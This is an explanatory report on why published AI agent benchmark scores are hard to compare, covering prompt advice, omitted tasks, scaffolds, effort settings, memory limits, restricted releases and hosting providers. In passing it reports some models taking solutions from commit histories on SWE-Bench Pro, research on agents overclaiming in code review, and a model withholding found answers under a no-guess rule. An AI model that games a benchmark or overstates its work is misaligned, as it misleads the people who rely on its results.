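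The label "zero-shot" also doesn't specify how the model is asked to act, so zero-shot scores for the same model can differ. The project page lists GPT-4o at 42.0% on the airline tasks with tool calling but 32.5% with ReAct, a method in which the model writes a thought before each action.

### Hints that companies add to the prompt

A developer can also help an agent by adding advice to its instructions, without showing it any complete conversations. Anthropic described doing this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model scored 37.0% on the airline tasks without the think tool, and 57.0% with the tool and a prompt that gave examples of how to reason about airline requests. The tool alone helped less. The 20-point gain is as large as the gap between eighth and second place in the Tool-Calling column above.

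The gain was much smaller on other tasks. On TAU-bench's retail tasks, the think tool without an extra prompt raised the score from 78.3% to 81.2%. Anthropic attributes the larger gain on the airline tasks to the airline's more complicated policy. On SWE-bench, a similar tool improved the score by 1.6% on average. A correction calculated on one set of tasks would therefore be wrong for another, even with the same model.

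Anthropic published both its 37% baseline and its improved score, so readers can compare the baseline with other companies' baseline results. It does not explain which conversations it used to develop the prompt. If it studied failures on the 50 test tasks and wrote advice to prevent them, some of the gain may not carry over to new customers, even if none of those tasks appear in the prompt.

In its launch notes for a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic disclosed similar additions for τ²-bench. It had added text to the airline and telecom policies, aimed at the model's known failures. It had also changed the instructions for the simulated telecom customer so that the customer would not end conversations incorrectly. The change to the customer may well have removed a real fault, but a competitor's model tested with the original customer was given a slightly different test.

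Quesma's *Tau² Benchmark*, a company blog post, reports a similar effect from rewriting the telecom policy. The new version replaced general descriptions with checklists of what the agent should check and do next. GPT-5-mini's score rose from 55% to 67.5%, which Quesma points out is higher than the 58% it cites for o3. But o3 was tested with the original policy and might have gained from the checklists too. The test may have used only 40 conversations, since every success rate Quesma reports for its own runs is a multiple of 2.5%. At that size, the 12.5-point gain would have a standard error of about 11 points.

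Rewording a prompt without adding information seems to matter less. HAL's page *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, original)* rates how well agents maintain their accuracy when the wording changes, and the top eight agents on its list have ratings from 0.84 to 1.00. If the rating is the share of accuracy that an agent keeps, the largest drop among them is from 51.6% to about 43%. A drop of that size is enough to change an agent's ranking, but it is less than half of Anthropic's gain from adding advice.

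A single instruction can also affect models differently. In AssistantBench, one of HAL's web benchmarks, agents are instructed not to guess. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, followed this so literally that they withheld answers even after finding the information they needed. A model that followed the instruction less strictly would have scored higher. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that trivial changes to a benchmark's setup, including the prompt, can reverse a reported result.

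### Designing a fair comparison

One option is to give every model the same prompt and examples, but the number of examples and the way of choosing them also have to be fixed. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 50.6% with one fixed example and 65.8% with two examples chosen to suit each task. The study compares GPT-4o with 11 agents that other researchers had trained from a smaller Qwen model. GPT-4o ranks second with the chosen examples but would rank tenth with the fixed one.

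Giving every model the same examples can still favour one of them. Developers often generate examples by saving a model's successful attempts, and these may best suit how that model works. GPT-4o's saved attempts also helped the smaller GPT-4o-mini, but both are OpenAI models, so this does not show that another company's model would benefit equally.

Alternatively, each developer could tune the prompt, with equal effort for every model. Each team could have the same number of trial runs on development tasks, and the organisers would withhold the test tasks until the prompts were final. Equal effort is hard to enforce, because a company that has spent months studying its own model's failures starts with an advantage. As with scaffolds on CORE-Bench, a table can show both results for every model.

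Under either design, the examples and the advice must come from outside the test set. The airline benchmark has only 50 tasks, and setting some aside for development would leave too few for a precise score, so it would be better to write new conversations for development. If a benchmark has several versions of the same scenario, they should all be in the same set, either development or test, as in AppWorld.

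HAL concludes that automated log analysis is essential, since nobody could have discovered the leak from the scores. Log analysis found it, but only after HAL had paid for the runs. A short program that searched the example file for the names and booking numbers in the test tasks could have found it before the first run, at almost no cost.

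## Model launches: different task sets, settings and machines

AI companies usually announce a new model with a table of benchmark scores and present the highest score in each row as the state of the art. They test their own model but often copy other models' scores from a leaderboard or a competitor's announcement. The scores in one row may therefore come from different tasks, settings and machines.

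### GPT-5 and the 23 missing tasks

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (August 2025) presented GPT-5 as state of the art in coding, with 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had released two days earlier, had a reported score of 74.5%. OpenAI compared GPT-5 only with its own older models, but readers who compared the two launches saw a 0.4-point lead for GPT-5.

GPT-5's score covers only 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI listed the other 23 in a footnote and said they "could not run on our infrastructure". Elsewhere on the page, it said the solutions to these tasks did not reliably pass on that infrastructure. This is a good reason to drop a task, because if the reference solution sometimes fails on a company's machines, a correct patch by the model will sometimes fail too.

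Anthropic had also scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on only 489 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, Anthropic used all 500 for later releases, so Opus 4.1's score presumably covers every task.

GPT-5 solved about 357 tasks, which is 74.9% of 477. Its score on the full benchmark depends on how many of the missing 23 it would have solved:

- none of them: 357/500 = 71.4%
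- all of them: (357 + 23)/500 = 76.0%

Opus 4.1's 74.5% lies inside this range, so the published figures don't show which model was ahead. GPT-5 would have needed to solve at least 16 of the 23 missing tasks to keep its lead. Comparing the models on GPT-5's 477 tasks is also inconclusive. Opus 4.1 solved about 372 tasks in total, so its score on those 477 could be anywhere from 73% to 78%, depending on how many of the tasks it solved were among the missing 23.

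The range is always as wide as the share of tasks left out. It is 4.6 points for GPT-5, 2.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 3.2 for Epoch AI's 484-task set.

The true effect is probably much smaller than these limits suggest. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5 mini's score on SWE-bench's own leaderboard would fall only from 59.9% to 59.8% without the 16 tasks that Epoch AI omits. Agents on that leaderboard had solved 11 of the 16 at least once, so most were solvable, though hard to run on Epoch AI's machines.

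But GPT-5's lead was also a fraction of a point, and its missing tasks were not a random sample. Seven of the 23 come from the plotting library matplotlib and only two from Django, which supplies nearly half of the benchmark's tasks. Even an honest omission can therefore change which model leads in a close comparison. Here the gap would have meant little even on identical tasks, because each score has a standard error of about two points from chance alone.

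Because OpenAI listed the tasks it omitted, anyone with Opus 4.1's task-by-task results could have made a fair comparison by scoring it on the same 477 tasks. Some companies repair tasks instead of omitting them. When Meta tested its first Muse Spark model, it fixed the tests for three tasks, including astropy-7606, which OpenAI omitted. Repairing tests keeps the total at 500, but the company's scores then come from a slightly different grader than other companies' scores.

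### Three scores on DeepSWE

In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, called Muse Spark "very competitive with frontier models" (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026). *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) pointed out that a reader going by the published numbers alone might conclude that Muse Spark was the best model for coding agents, ahead of GPT-6, with Fable 5.1 far behind.

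DeepSWE is the set of 113 coding tasks that Artificial Analysis chose to replace SWE-Bench Pro. Its maker, Datacurve, keeps a public leaderboard. According to Epoch AI, every model runs in mini-SWE-agent without internet access and attempts every task four times. Timeouts count as failures, but faults at the model provider or in the infrastructure are excluded from the score.

The three companies' scores for their own models came with much less information:

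| | Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 67.4% | 75.4% | 74.1% |
| Scaffold | Not stated | mini-SWE-agent | Not stated |
| Reasoning effort | Maximum | Maximum | Best result at any setting |
| Attempts | Average of five | Not given with the score | Not stated |
| Source of rivals' scores | No rivals listed | Datacurve's leaderboard | Not stated |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the details for Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives those for GPT-6. Muse Spark's score is from Meta's product page, *Muse Spark 1.3*. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026), which summarizes Meta's evaluation report, describes the scaffold and gives the source of the rivals' scores.

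Each task is worth 0.9 points, so Muse Spark's lead over GPT-6 is about one and a half tasks. OpenAI's table also includes Gemini 3.8 Flash at 73.8%, Claude Opus 5 at 73.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 72.7%. All five models are within three tasks of one another, which is too close to rank them.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of a single agent on SWE-bench Verified can differ by more than that, and DeepSWE has fewer than a quarter as many tasks.

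Meta's comparison with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is the most consistent of these, since all three models used mini-SWE-agent at maximum effort. Meta lists Opus 5 at 74.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.0%. The public leaderboard showed whole percentages, so Meta probably added a decimal zero to rounded scores. This makes its lead over Opus 5 look like 1.4 points instead of 1.7, though both gaps amount to less than two tasks.

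Fable 5.1 is 6.7 points (about eight tasks) behind GPT-6 and 8 points (about nine tasks) behind Muse Spark. Gaps that large are less likely to be due to luck alone, but they do not show that Fable 5.1 is the weaker programmer. Anthropic read the model's failed attempts and found that it sometimes did more than the task required, such as checking inputs and raising errors, and that the hidden tests then rejected work that was equally good or better. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened. Epoch AI says the same tests check only behaviour, not a particular implementation, which conflicts with Anthropic's account.

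One gap in Meta's table is large enough to be meaningful. The previous version, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 55.0%, about 20 points less than version 1.3. Meta ran the older model one effort level lower, which may explain some of the gain, but a customer who switched from the old model and setting to the new ones would probably see a real improvement.

The companies have not since agreed on a scaffold. In October, according to the summary site LLM Reference, Google tested Gemini 4 Argon on DeepSWE with mini-SWE-agent, and the Chinese company Moonshot tested Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Code. The DeepSWE leaderboard uses only mini-SWE-agent, but Datacurve's software can also run several companies' own scaffolds, according to its description on Harbor, a site that hosts benchmarks.

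### Choosing the best setting

More reasoning effort does not always raise a score. On FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, Fable 5.1 scores highest at medium effort. At higher settings it solves more tasks but also makes small changes nobody asked for, such as editing a documentation page. The grader fails any patch that touches files outside the task.

Anthropic reported Fable 5.1's medium-effort score on FrontierCode but only its maximum-effort score on DeepSWE. OpenAI's table uses the best result at any effort. If Fable 5.1's thoroughness hurts it on DeepSWE too, it might have scored higher there at a lower setting. OpenAI's table may therefore compare GPT-6 at its best setting with Fable 5.1 at a weaker one.

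Taking the maximum also inflates the score by chance. Suppose a model has five effort settings that all work equally well, and each measured score has a random error of 1.5 points. The highest of the five will on average be about 1.7 points above the true value, which is more than the gap between GPT-6 and Muse Spark. A company can avoid this by using other tasks to choose the setting, or by running the best setting again and reporting the second score.

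Developers can score repeated attempts at a task in two ways. Averaging the attempts, as Anthropic does, makes the score more precise without changing its expected value. Meta averaged 15 attempts per task when it tested the first Muse Spark on SWE-bench Verified. Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds raises the score. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of SRE-Bench tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. In these tasks, a model has to work out what a program does without its source code.

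That 13-point gain cannot be calculated from the single-attempt score, so no formula can correct a table that mixes single-attempt and four-attempt scores. If GPT-5.6 Sol had a 55.9% chance of solving every task, independently on each attempt, it would have solved about 96% within four attempts. It gained far less because it tended to fail the same tasks repeatedly.

Extra instructions can also affect a close result. On FrontierCode, OpenAI instructed GPT-6 to avoid unrelated clean-up and unnecessary test files. OpenAI says these instructions resemble those in its Codex product and were not tuned for the benchmark. Anthropic found that asking Fable 5.1 to be brief reduced its unrequested edits, but reported the score without that instruction. GPT-6 leads by 64.5% to 63.6% on the larger version of the test, and OpenAI's added instructions could easily explain the gap.

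### One model, several scores

Some models appear in more than one company's table, which makes it possible to compare the tables themselves. These are the scores for two models on OSWorld 2.0, counting partially completed tasks, and on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows:

| | Anthropic's figure | OpenAI's figure | Meta's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 70.2% | 68.3% |
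| OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 18.1% | 46.7% |

OpenAI explains part of the OSWorld difference in a footnote. OpenAI used the official settings and only the tasks that work without internet access, whereas Anthropic had modified some tasks and their grading. GPT-6 scored 72.6% on OpenAI's version, which is 2.4 points above the Opus 5 score in OpenAI's table but 2.8 points below the score Anthropic reported for Opus 5.

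Meta's AutomationBench scores are so much higher than OpenAI's that Meta must have used a different version of the test or a very different setup. GPT-6 beat Opus 5, which is in both companies' tables, by 14.5 points in OpenAI's, while Muse Spark 1.3 scored slightly below Opus 5 in Meta's. This suggests that GPT-6 is better than Muse Spark on this benchmark, although Muse Spark's reported score is eight points higher (49.6% against 41.4%). The comparison is rough, since a change of setup need not affect every model equally, but it is safer than comparing the two reported scores directly.

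Marie traced some of the scores to their sources. Google said it took its OSWorld score for Opus 5 from Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI did not name a source for its rivals' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but they exactly match three figures from Anthropic.

Marie doesn't object to the copying, which can be fairer than running a competitor's model in an unfamiliar setup. But the comparison can be unfair when a company tests its own model with the newest scaffold and the highest effort, after trying many configurations, and then compares the result with an older, rounded or lower-effort score for a rival. According to Tenten, Meta cautioned that it had done its best with other companies' models but had not necessarily found their best settings.

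### Memory limits on Terminal-Bench

The computer that runs the agent also affects the score. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* described an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose 89 tasks include compiling software and fitting statistical models. Anthropic had noticed that its scores did not match those on the official leaderboard, and that errors in its computing cluster were causing up to 6% of tasks to fail.

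Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. A container has two settings for these resources: the amount the system guarantees and the limit at which the system shuts the container down. Anthropic's cluster set both to the recommended amount, so it shut down any container that briefly needed more memory. The company that hosted the leaderboard's runs let containers exceed the recommendation temporarily.

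Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six different limits, from the recommended amounts to no limit. The Claude model, scaffold and tasks stayed the same.

| Limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear difference (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

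Here p is the probability of a gap at least this large if the limit had no effect, so the six-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Raising resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes. This hardly changed the score, because in most of the attempts that had crashed, the agent was following an approach that would have failed anyway.

Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost four. Even if every attempt that no longer crashed had succeeded, that would account for less than half of the rise. The rest must come from approaches that only work with plenty of memory, such as installing large libraries or running heavy test suites.

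In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a model of how several variables depend on one another. Some models begin by installing the usual Python packages for data analysis. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch using only Python's standard library, which takes little memory. The first approach works only under a generous limit, so a tight one favours models that take the second.

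The limit could therefore change which of two models ranks higher, although Anthropic did not show this. It found that the effect had the same direction in several Claude models but varied in size, and it had not rigorously tested other companies' models.

The effect of extra memory also depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, giving the agent five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Those tasks need less memory. Anthropic noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when many customers use it, but it did not measure this.

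Six points is large compared with typical leads. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, which covers the next version of the benchmark, 14 of the 17 gaps between neighbouring entries are smaller than three points, and half are 0.7 points or less. Six more points would move the tenth-place agent to fourth. Entries on one leaderboard normally share a hosting service, so the full six points matter more when a company compares its own run with someone else's.

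Anthropic advises readers to doubt leads of less than three points unless the companies have documented and matched their setups. It recommends that benchmark builders state both the guaranteed amount of computing resources and the shutdown limit. It says the gap between them should be wide enough to prevent accidental crashes but narrow enough that scores at the two levels do not clearly differ. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a shutdown limit of three times the recommended amount met this condition.

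### What Terminal-Bench repaired

Terminal-Bench's maintainers released version 2.1 with repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks. Their Terminal-Bench's *Benchmarks* page credits an earlier repaired edition by the Chinese company Z.ai as the inspiration. Snorkel AI groups the faults into three kinds:

- Nine tasks relied on something on the internet that had changed since the benchmark came out.
- Eight had too little time, memory or processing power, so that even the reference solution did not always finish.
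- The others had instructions that did not match the tests. One asked for a query in PostgreSQL, a database system, but the tests expected the dialect of another system, Spark.

Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, report that scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents while the ranking stayed nearly the same (rank correlation 0.958). That is reassuring for the ranking as a whole but less so for state-of-the-art claims, which depend on first place. In Snorkel AI's list of 14 combinations of model and scaffold, GPT-5.4 led GPT-5.3-Codex by 2.7 points before the repairs and trailed it by 1.8 afterwards, with both models running in Codex CLI.

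The repairs also helped some scaffolds more than others. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 58.0% to 70.1% in Claude Code, but only from 62.9% to 63.8% in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own scaffold, which reversed the order of the two scaffolds for this model. On average, the seven combinations that used the model developer's own scaffold gained 7.1 points, compared with 2.5 for the seven that used Terminus 2. The developers' scaffolds may use more memory or depend more on outside downloads, but the published figures don't show the cause.

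Time limits explain another large gap. Buchanan and colleagues found that moving an OpenAI model from Codex CLI to Terminus 2 lowered its score on version 2.1 by up to 29.9 points, and that the gap closed when they allowed more time per task. The model could solve the tasks in either scaffold but worked too slowly in Terminus 2. Speed matters to customers, but someone who saw only the scores would have concluded that Terminus 2 made the model much less capable.

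For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench maintainers used Anthropic's method to set each task's resources and gave every task an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely reach. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's article, ran the calibration experiments. This is a little awkward because an employee of one competitor helped set the conditions for all of them, but the maintainers publish the data.

Scores from different machines now seem to agree fairly well. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 5 scored 52.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 42.0%; on the public leaderboard, they scored 51.8% and 44.5%. But the settings still don't suit every model equally. The maintainers report that Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes reached its output length limit, and that they had not switched on an option for longer output that might have helped.

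GPT-6 leads Fable 5.1 on this version by 57.9% to 55.8%. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, with 15 attempts at each of the 66 tasks, and reports a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for its scores. OpenAI reports neither a scaffold nor a margin of error for GPT-6. Chance could account for the 2.1-point lead, even without any difference in scaffold or machines.

### Scores for products and scores for models

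Companies have a reasonable case for reporting their best configuration, because it is closer to what customers use, as with scaffolds on CORE-Bench. OpenAI makes this argument about a benchmark of software attacks that stops the agent after 300 turns. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% under that limit and 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits, and OpenAI points out that real customers would not face it. The best configuration is also the most informative for dangerous abilities, because a safety assessment has to consider the most the model can do.

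The usual reply is that such a score measures a product, not a model. SWE-bench's maintainers accept elaborate scaffolds as legitimate ways to fix software and include them on the main leaderboard. They added a view in which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent because they had originally wanted to compare language models. For a similar reason, Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results for combinations of model and scaffold.

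The size of a model's lead can depend on which scaffold each model uses. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Claude Fable 5 is 0.6 points ahead of GPT-5.5 when each uses its developer's scaffold, and 2.5 points ahead when both use Terminus 2. Models don't always score highest in their developer's own scaffold. Gemini 3 Pro scored 65.8% in Google's Gemini CLI and 73.9% in Terminus 2.

The argument from customers' experience also holds only if customers can buy the tested configuration. Tenten reports that when Meta published Muse Spark's 75.4% on DeepSWE, the maximum effort setting that produced the score was still awaiting safety tests. OpenAI warns that its research setup may give slightly different output from ChatGPT.

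Some comparisons in launch documents avoid these problems. Anthropic's system card cites FrontierSWE, a set of 34 very long engineering tasks from the company Proximal. Proximal ran every model itself, in its own scaffold, at maximum effort and with five attempts per task. On a scale from 0 to 1, Fable 5.1 scored 0.57, Opus 5 scored 0.52 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.32. Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 here but is six points behind it on DeepSWE. Anthropic chose which outside results to include, but it did not control the test conditions. A gap as large as the one between Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol is also much better evidence about the models than any of the small leads on DeepSWE.

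## Unequal access to models: old baselines, missing rows and restricted releases

Testers can compare models on equal terms only if they can run all of them. Companies often sell a new model in their own products before they let outsiders connect it to other software, and they offer some models only to chosen partners. Research papers often have a related fault, which is that they compare a new method tested with a new model to an older method's score with an older model.

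### The February 2026 leaderboard

In February 2026, SWE-bench's maintainers ran the latest models on SWE-bench Verified, using mini-SWE-agent and the same system prompt for all of them. The leaderboard's rules allow general fixes and clearer instructions but no tuning for higher scores. In the blog post *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) listed the top ten and noted that OpenAI's best coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, was absent. He suggested that it might not yet be available through OpenAI's API, which other programs use to access its models.

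In *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), dated 5 February, OpenAI offered the model only to paying ChatGPT users, in the various versions of Codex, and promised API access "soon". Its *Changelog* (2026) dates the API release to 24 February, five days after Willison's post. Mini-SWE-agent therefore could not have reached it through OpenAI's API when the post appeared, but this doesn't establish why the maintainers left the model out.

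Many programmers were already using the model. GitHub (2026) had begun adding it to Copilot, its coding assistant, on 9 February. The maintainers could have tested the model in Codex, but it would then have been the only one tested with a different scaffold and prompt.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 76.8%, among the models that the maintainers could run that month. Two rival models were missing, and each could have pushed others down one place, so a model listed third might really rank anywhere from third to fifth. OpenAI's highest entry was the older GPT-5.2, four points behind the leader, so someone who looked only at the chart might have concluded that OpenAI had fallen behind.

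Missing models are also more likely to be strong ones, because companies have no security reason to hold back a weak model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed full API access to GPT-5.3-Codex because the abilities that made it good at programming also raised cybersecurity concerns.

OpenAI's announcement gave no SWE-bench Verified score for the new model. The model's gains over GPT-5.2 on other benchmarks varied too much to indicate what that score would be. It gained 1.2 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 15.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

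Vals AI's SWE-bench list has results for GPT-5.3-Codex in the same scaffold:

| Model | SWE-bench, February 2026 | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.8% | 75.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.8% | 74.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.6% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 78.0% |

GPT-5.3-Codex is 1.6 points ahead of Opus 4.5 on Vals AI's list, so it might have taken first place in February, but the two lists differ too much to be sure. All of SWE-bench's top ten also appear on Vals AI's list, where their scores are between 3.4 points lower and 3.0 points higher, perhaps because of different reasoning settings or luck. If the difference for GPT-5.3-Codex was in that range, it would have scored between 75.0% and 81.4% in February, placing it anywhere from fifth to a clear first.

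First place was uncertain even among the models that took part. The top four were within six tasks of one another, and Opus 4.6 is ahead of Opus 4.5 on Vals AI's list.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over five trials. The next-best model in Anthropic's table, Opus 4.6, scored 80.8%, and a 13-point gap on 500 tasks is far too large to be due to chance.

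Anthropic kept the model off general sale because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. Government bodies and other outside groups tested the model for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. An ordinary benchmark tester could not repeat the 93.9% result when Anthropic published it.

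Anthropic could test its competitors' public models, but those competitors could not test Mythos Preview. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic reported 82% for Mythos Preview and copied OpenAI's 75.1% for GPT-5.4, with a warning that OpenAI had used a specialised scaffold. When Anthropic ran GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI, the model scored 68.3%. Mythos Preview therefore leads by about 7 or 14 points, depending on which GPT-5.4 score one uses. Outsiders can check both GPT-5.4 scores by rerunning the model, but they had no way to check the 82%.

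The same applies to contamination. Anthropic removed the SWE-bench tasks that Mythos Preview seemed most likely to have memorised, 8% to 15% of each version of the benchmark, and found that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. This is good evidence that memorisation does not explain most of the lead, but it comes from the model's maker. OpenAI could prompt Anthropic's and Google's models directly when it checked them for memorised tasks.

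Mythos Preview's 93.9% from April has become easier to believe, because by September seven models on Vals AI's list had scored higher, all using mini-SWE-agent. But the list has no result for Mythos Preview, so it can't be used to confirm that score.

Anthropic has also restricted access to later Mythos models. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, even existing customers lost access to Mythos 5 for a time. Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations after the government lifted export controls.

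A company that restricts access to a model can still publish the model's patches and trajectories for outsiders to re-grade. Outsiders could then find false passes and copied fixes, but they would still have to trust the company's account of the test conditions. An independent evaluator with access to the model could check those conditions too.

Repeating a test with public models can change the result. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, compares its own scores with those that OpenAI and Anthropic reported:

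| Model | Company's score | CAIS, in Terminus 2 | CAIS, in Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 56.7% | – |

GPT-5.4 leads by 4.3 points in the companies' figures, but Opus 4.6 leads by 6.2 when both run in the Terminus 2 scaffold. Opus 4.6 still leads by two points when GPT-5.4 runs in OpenAI's own scaffold, though a gap that small could be due to chance.

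Access to the answers can also be unequal. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after some models took solutions from projects' commit histories.

### New methods with new models

Suppose a research team invents a method for coding agents, tests it with this year's model and scores 60%. The team compares this with the 40% that an older method scored two years ago, with the model of that time, and reports a 20-point gain. These invented figures show what the team would have found if it had tested both methods with both models:

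| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 40% | 58% |
| New method | 42% | 60% |

The new method adds two points with either model. The other 18 points of the gain come from the new model, which the team did not develop. Running the old method with the new model is enough to show this.

Real gains from new models can be even larger. According to SWE-bench's home page, mini-SWE-agent scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified in July 2025. Fourteen months later, Vals AI listed a newer version of the same scaffold at 97% with Claude Opus 5. A team that built its own scaffold for Opus 5 and scored 95% could claim a 30-point improvement over the 2025 result, even though its scaffold scored two points lower than mini-SWE-agent with the same model.

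Vals AI's results also include a case where such a comparison would favour the wrong scaffold. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in Codex, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code. Both models did better in mini-SWE-agent, the simpler scaffold, though the 2.8-point difference for Opus could be luck. But comparing Opus 4.8 in Claude Code with GPT-5.5 in mini-SWE-agent would put Claude Code 3.2 points ahead.

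Researchers sometimes have good reasons to copy an old score. Rerunning the older method costs money, and it is impossible if the developers never released their code.

### *AI Agents That Matter*

Even with the same model on both sides, a comparison can be unfair if the new method calls the model many times and the baseline calls it once. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues examined this problem in 2024 experiments, reported in *AI Agents That Matter* (2025). They chose three agents with high scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. All three run their code on each problem's example tests. When the code fails, LDB debugs it, Reflexion writes down what went wrong before trying again, and LATS explores alternative solutions.

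Kapoor and colleagues compared these agents with three much simpler methods:

- Retry calls the model again if its code fails the example tests, up to five times.
- Warming does the same but gradually raises the temperature, a setting that makes the model's output more random.
- Escalation starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

Kapoor and colleagues ran every method five times and found no significant difference in accuracy between warming and the best of the three agents. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost more than 50 times as much. Nearly all of the cost was for calls to GPT-4. They knew of no paper that had compared a new HumanEval agent with any of the three simple methods, so researchers had credited planning and debugging with gains that may have come from extra attempts.

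Those results apply to short problems with example tests, which an agent can use to decide when to try again. Kapoor and colleagues left open whether the more elaborate methods would help on harder tasks, such as those in SWE-bench, where the agent doesn't see the tests. The models they used are also long out of date.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had current coding agents improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. The score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on flights the agent never saw. They ran three scaffolds with two models, 52 times for each combination.

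Here too, keeping the best of three valid attempts, chosen on a separate set of flights, raised the typical score by 0.0081, almost as much as the 0.0091 gained by switching to a larger model from the same family. A team that reports the best of three attempts for its own method and a single attempt for the old one will therefore tend to find an improvement even if the two methods are equally good.

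Scores typically varied more between repeated runs of one combination than between the averages of the six combinations. With three runs each, the worse of two combinations scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. Costs differed far more than scores, as they had on HumanEval. In one comparison with the same model, a run cost $0.08 in a scaffold called pi and $1.86 in Claude Code, mostly because the provider's discount for recently processed text applied much more often in pi.

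The larger model also helped more than twice as much in pi as in either of the other scaffolds, although this difference was no longer clear on flights from a later year. Real results can therefore be less regular than the invented table above, so a team has to run the old method with the new model instead of estimating the score.

### Same model, different provider

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained network for download, so anyone may host it. Testers often use such a model through a hosting company, or provider, and the choice of provider can change the score. Epoch AI considers the provider the largest source of variation in benchmark results, especially for open models.

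In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) hid defects in collections of files and asked agents to review them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed 61% of the defects when Baidu hosted it and 42% when Novita did, with 50 runs for each provider. The scaffold (Claude Code), tasks and reasoning setting were the same.

Those runs included 150 chances per provider to find a defect. If these were independent, the 19-point gap would have a standard error of about six points. But an agent that skips half the files will probably miss several defects at once. If each run counts as one observation, the standard error is about ten points and the gap is borderline significant. The same experiment with a Qwen model found a difference of only four points between two providers.

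Epoch AI ran its own tests on a set of science questions and found several ways a provider can lower a score. Some providers refused requests when traffic was heavy, returned empty answers or cut answers off early. Amazon's service did not receive the reasoning setting for one model, so the model did equally well at low, medium and high effort. Epoch AI deliberately counted failed requests as wrong answers, so the differences between providers were larger than a tester who retries failed requests until they work would see.

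Agents are probably more vulnerable than models that answer one question, because an error at any step can spoil the rest of the task. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on TAU-bench between its own API and the standard format that most providers share. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes one fault that could have such an effect. Moonshot's Kimi models need their earlier reasoning returned at each step, and if a scaffold drops it, the model continues without its plan. Moonshot's API now checks that the user's software returns the reasoning.

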